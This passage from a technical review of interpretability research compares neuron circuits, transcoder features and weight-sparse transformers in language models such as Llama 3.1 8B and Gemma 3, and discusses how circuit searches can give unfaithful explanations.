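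Arora and colleagues first estimated effects with integrated gradients. This method moves each neuron's activation in ten steps from its value for "The parent" to its value for "The parents" and measures how sensitive the score is to the activation at each step. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation to estimate the neuron's effect. With these estimates, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLPs' outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder entries.

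A better estimation method, called RelP, closed the remaining gap. It holds several quantities fixed at their values for the current sentence, including the attention pattern and the factor by which SiLU scales each neuron's sum. The remaining calculation is linear except where a gated neuron multiplies two sums. For a product of 2 and 3, multiplying each input by its sensitivity gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the true product, so RelP halves the result. About 200 neurons selected with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has about 459,000 neurons at each position. RelP is used only to select the neurons, and the final test uses the original model.

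### Why the place of measurement matters

An MLP's output is the sum of the vectors that its neurons write to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of these vectors has 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron's vector is spread evenly over them, any 100 coordinates contain only 2.4% of its squared length. Including that neuron's whole contribution takes one unit in a circuit made of neurons, but would take thousands in a circuit made of output coordinates. Earlier comparisons often treated the output coordinates as the neurons, which made neurons look much worse than dictionaries.

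Circuit size is a test whose result depends on the choice of basis. Suppose that changing "parent" to "parents" changes two neurons' activations by (1, 0), and the score's sensitivity to them is (2, 0). The total effect is the dot product, 2, and all of it comes through the first neuron. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41). The total effect is still 2, but each axis now contributes 1, so the circuit needs two units instead of one.

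Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the elementwise nonlinearity, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models. But they compared neurons with output coordinates, which have no nonlinearity of their own, rather than with random rotations of the same neurons' activations. Even a comparison with random rotations might favour the neurons partly because the nonlinearity concentrates activity on a few of them. Small circuits are still better evidence than high kurtosis, because they show that the model's behaviour depends on the few neurons in the circuit.

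This task is also easy to trace through neurons. Nearly every English sentence requires the model to distinguish singular from plural, and in toy networks, important and common features were the most likely to get their own neurons. The score compares only two forms of the same verb, so the circuit doesn't have to include whatever makes the model expect a verb. A small circuit for this task is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores rarer features.

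Many neurons in the circuits responded to grammatical number. One in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 30, activated positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, many of them singular.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had studied this task in another model using *cross-layer transcoders*, whose units can each write to several layers instead of one. They found separate groups of features for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin".

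In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched those from the earlier study. To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a constant. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way their descriptions suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

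These experiments show that single neurons can have a clear and consistent role in a computation, but not that most of the circuit is interpretable. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. They also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

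Finding the intermediate step in the neurons is useful because a learned replacement can hide such steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model whose true computation is known. There, cross-layer transcoders could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

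If neurons and learned features give similar circuits, some of the learned features may simply be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared each transcoder unit's read and write directions with those of every neuron in the MLP that the transcoder imitates.

A gated neuron has two reading directions, W_gate and W_up, so they first had to combine these into one. When its gate sum g is large, the neuron's activation is roughly gu, where u is its other sum. The direction in the input that changes the activation fastest is then

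u × W_gate + g × W_up.

If g and u are similar in size, this vector points roughly along W_up + W_gate when u is positive and W_up − W_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, that write in opposite directions.

They call a transcoder unit a *neuron feature* if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. These similarities are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction's highest cosine similarity with any neuron's reading direction would be about 0.08.

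Neuron features usually make up a small part of the dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other units. The table gives results for six of the transcoders. The first two columns of percentages use a threshold of 0.6 and a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two use a threshold of 0.7 and average over each half of the model.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, early half | Share of activations, late half |
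|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders, neuron features accounted for more than half of activations in the late half of the layers at the stricter threshold. Whether late layers consist largely of neuron features therefore depends on the threshold, the layer and the transcoder, though the share is substantial in nearly every case.

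The matches also extend to behaviour. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and silencing them reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder units that write to the same small set of directions, and removing all of them reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these 24 as products of incomplete training. But accuracy fell much further when all 87 were removed than when only the 63 were, which suggests that the 24 carry at least some of the same information.

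### Slopes and repeated training

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs yet respond differently when the input changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these responses using the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. They flattened each Jacobian into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's vector and the MLP's.

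In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other units together. In late layers, the MLP's own strongest neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder, even though the researchers kept only as many neurons as the transcoder had active units.

This test doesn't automatically penalise features that several neurons share. Each unit's similarity depends on how far the MLP's output moves along the unit's writing direction when the input moves along its reading direction. Ten active neurons that jointly compute a feature could produce this movement as well as one could. The result therefore suggests that most of the other units describe the MLP's local computation poorly. They might still detect real features, because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ greatly from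 the direction the network stores it along. Slopes describe only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well the transcoders predict the effects of larger ones.

Neuron features are also more likely to recur when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. This matters because dictionaries trained on the same data often contain different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with 262,144 units on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, keeping a fixed number of units active. About 20,400 units in each transcoder had a close match in its pair, and 62% of these were neuron features. Overall, 89% of neuron features recurred.

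The result was very different for transcoders in which each unit has its own learned activation threshold. About 67,000 units recurred, but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring units did not match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix without explaining it, and it contradicts their general claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. These recurring units are good candidates for features that several neurons share, though both runs used the same data and training method and could therefore share some errors.

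Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a model's MLPs either with transcoders or with only the strongest few dozen neurons for each token plus a trained linear correction. The neurons with the correction kept the model's predictions closer to the original, but the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. The neurons had an advantage in the first comparison, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reproduce each layer's output.

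### What single neurons miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found features that transcoders captured but single neurons did not. They searched the first six layers for units that detected each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder units and 0.0% with neurons.

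The neurons did contain the information, since a probe that used eight of them distinguished the pairs from similar phrases almost perfectly, but each of the eight responded more strongly to something else. Superposition predicts this when a layer of 10,240 neurons represents thousands of individually rare features. It is also consistent with the better result in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many more neurons, about 90,000 per layer, divided among specialised groups called experts. The match rate for these neurons was 20.1%.

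But the transcoder may have built some of its pair detectors itself, because a combination of two words is easy to detect in a layer that receives both. The results also depended heavily on the transcoder's training method. In Qwen 3 4B, one method gave a match rate of 21.7% and another 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original models represent such features.

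A separate test measured how consistent each unit's activations are. A language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two an additional passage activated. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder units when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activation strengths. Many neurons therefore seem monosemantic only near the top of their range, like those in the toy networks whose neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones.

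In the circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced through nine transcoders, neuron features were also less common in early layers. They made up at most 33% of units in the first third of the layers, compared with 38% to 77% in the last third. Early layers recognise words and phrases, which far outnumber neurons, so combinations of neurons are more useful there.

Even in late layers, a feature can depend on several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and none of them represented only "red". One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "Ted". One transcoder had a unit whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Its writing direction was close to

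0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colour) + 0.15 × (words like "rid" and "rip") + 0.09 × (the letter R),

where each description stands for one neuron's writing direction. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the unit's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The neurons that respond to "transparent" and to colours in general would together indicate "red" more precisely than either could alone. But another transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features at this point in its circuit, so the example doesn't establish that the model treats "red" as a separate unit.

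### Copying features or copying a sum

Transcoders could learn units that match an MLP's neurons either because those neurons store features or because the MLP output they are trained to imitate is a sum over its neurons. The training objective rewards accurate outputs and few active units, but not units with a single meaning.

Suppose one neuron fires for both poetry and dice. It writes in the same direction either way, so a transcoder can reproduce its output perfectly with one polysemantic unit. Splitting that unit into one for poetry and one for dice would not make the reproduction more accurate, and if the two never occur together, it would not reduce the number of active units either. The transcoder's training objective therefore does not favor separating the two meanings, and a unit that copies the neuron is just as polysemantic.

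The objective does favour real features when each one activates several neurons. If poetry always activates the same ten neurons in the same proportions, a transcoder can replace those ten neurons with one feature. Frequent neuron features are therefore evidence that many of a late layer's strongest neurons do not activate in such fixed groups. This is evidence against a code in which every feature is spread over many neurons, but it does not show whether each neuron has one meaning.

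Shabalin and Piotrowski tested imitation more directly by training a new MLP to reproduce the outputs of layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and no sparsity requirement. With as many neurons as the original, the new MLP reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold. With half as many, it reproduced 28.2%, and with a quarter, 6.3%. A neuron's average squared activation was the best predictor of whether it had a copy.

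A network can learn copies of neurons by imitating the layer, without any pressure to find interpretable features. The theorem on shared axes may explain this, because a network that matches another closely enough has to bend in the same places. A sparse autoencoder trained only on an MLP's outputs also learned some neuron directions, but this is equally weak evidence that those directions are meaningful, because the neuron axes stand out even in noise passed through ReLU.

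A useful control would be to train a transcoder on an MLP with random weights, adjusted so that its activations matched a trained model's in size and sparsity. That MLP would have learned no features, so the frequency of neuron features in the transcoder would show how often a transcoder copies neurons just because it is trained to imitate the MLP.

The units that do not match neurons may not be features either. In one kind of transcoder, these units stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while the units that matched neurons moved almost completely away from theirs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started the reading directions at the neurons' own directions, 92% were still at least loosely aligned with a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss from either start, so transcoders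 with very different directions can reproduce the layer about equally well.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train the network so its neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point where they measured them.

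Sparse weights make the axes special throughout the model, including in the residual stream. A neuron needs one nonzero weight to read a feature stored on one coordinate of the stream. If the feature is rotated 45 degrees toward another coordinate, the neuron needs two, and after a random rotation it needs a nonzero weight for nearly every coordinate. Spreading a feature over many coordinates uses up connections that the model could use for something else. Sparse weights constrain every connection, whereas SoLU constrained only the MLP activations. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that sparse weights ensure the network's interactions are sparse, but that training such a network takes a great deal of compute.

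Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target level of performance with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models of the same general ability. Removing a circuit from the full model also severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

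The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts.

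Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is correct, the model should make particular mistakes, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list lowered the average so much that the model predicted only one. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour that they had not used to find it.

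Not all the neurons became monosemantic. In the harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several units that also did other things, though less than in ordinary models. Only some units in the quotation mark circuit had the same meaning across all the training data. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this problem by testing whether single weights have an explanation that holds across the full training distribution.

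Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Their results show that a network can compute with much more interpretable neurons when its training strongly favours them, but not that ordinary networks, trained without the sparsity constraint, do so.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

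A small circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. A search over thousands of units can find a set whose removal causes errors that happen to cancel out, so the remaining circuit still gives the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units at their average activations is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

A later replication on small language models found several examples. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about ten units could do this. The researcher then changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave the new answers more than 95% of the time. The model had never learned this task, so the circuit's success came from the choice of which units to remove.

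Circuits for a meaningful task could also be wrong. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search used only sentences whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. This shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the circuits were nearly always wrong.

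Some units changed their role when the search removed the others. For example, one unit distinguished questions from statements in a circuit but not in the full model. A clear and accurate explanation of the circuit could therefore be false of the model. Most of these experiments set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the problem worse. The results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse weights.

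Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits are probably less vulnerable, because the researchers ranked neurons by estimated effect and did not search through combinations for the best final score. The low completeness values also show that the neurons outside the circuit could not do the task without the ones in it. But a ranking can still favour neurons whose effects depend on what else the researchers ablate. A stricter test would ablate many subsets of the neurons outside the circuit, some chosen at random and some chosen to cause as much damage as possible. If those neurons don't matter for the task, the circuit should work whichever of them are missing.
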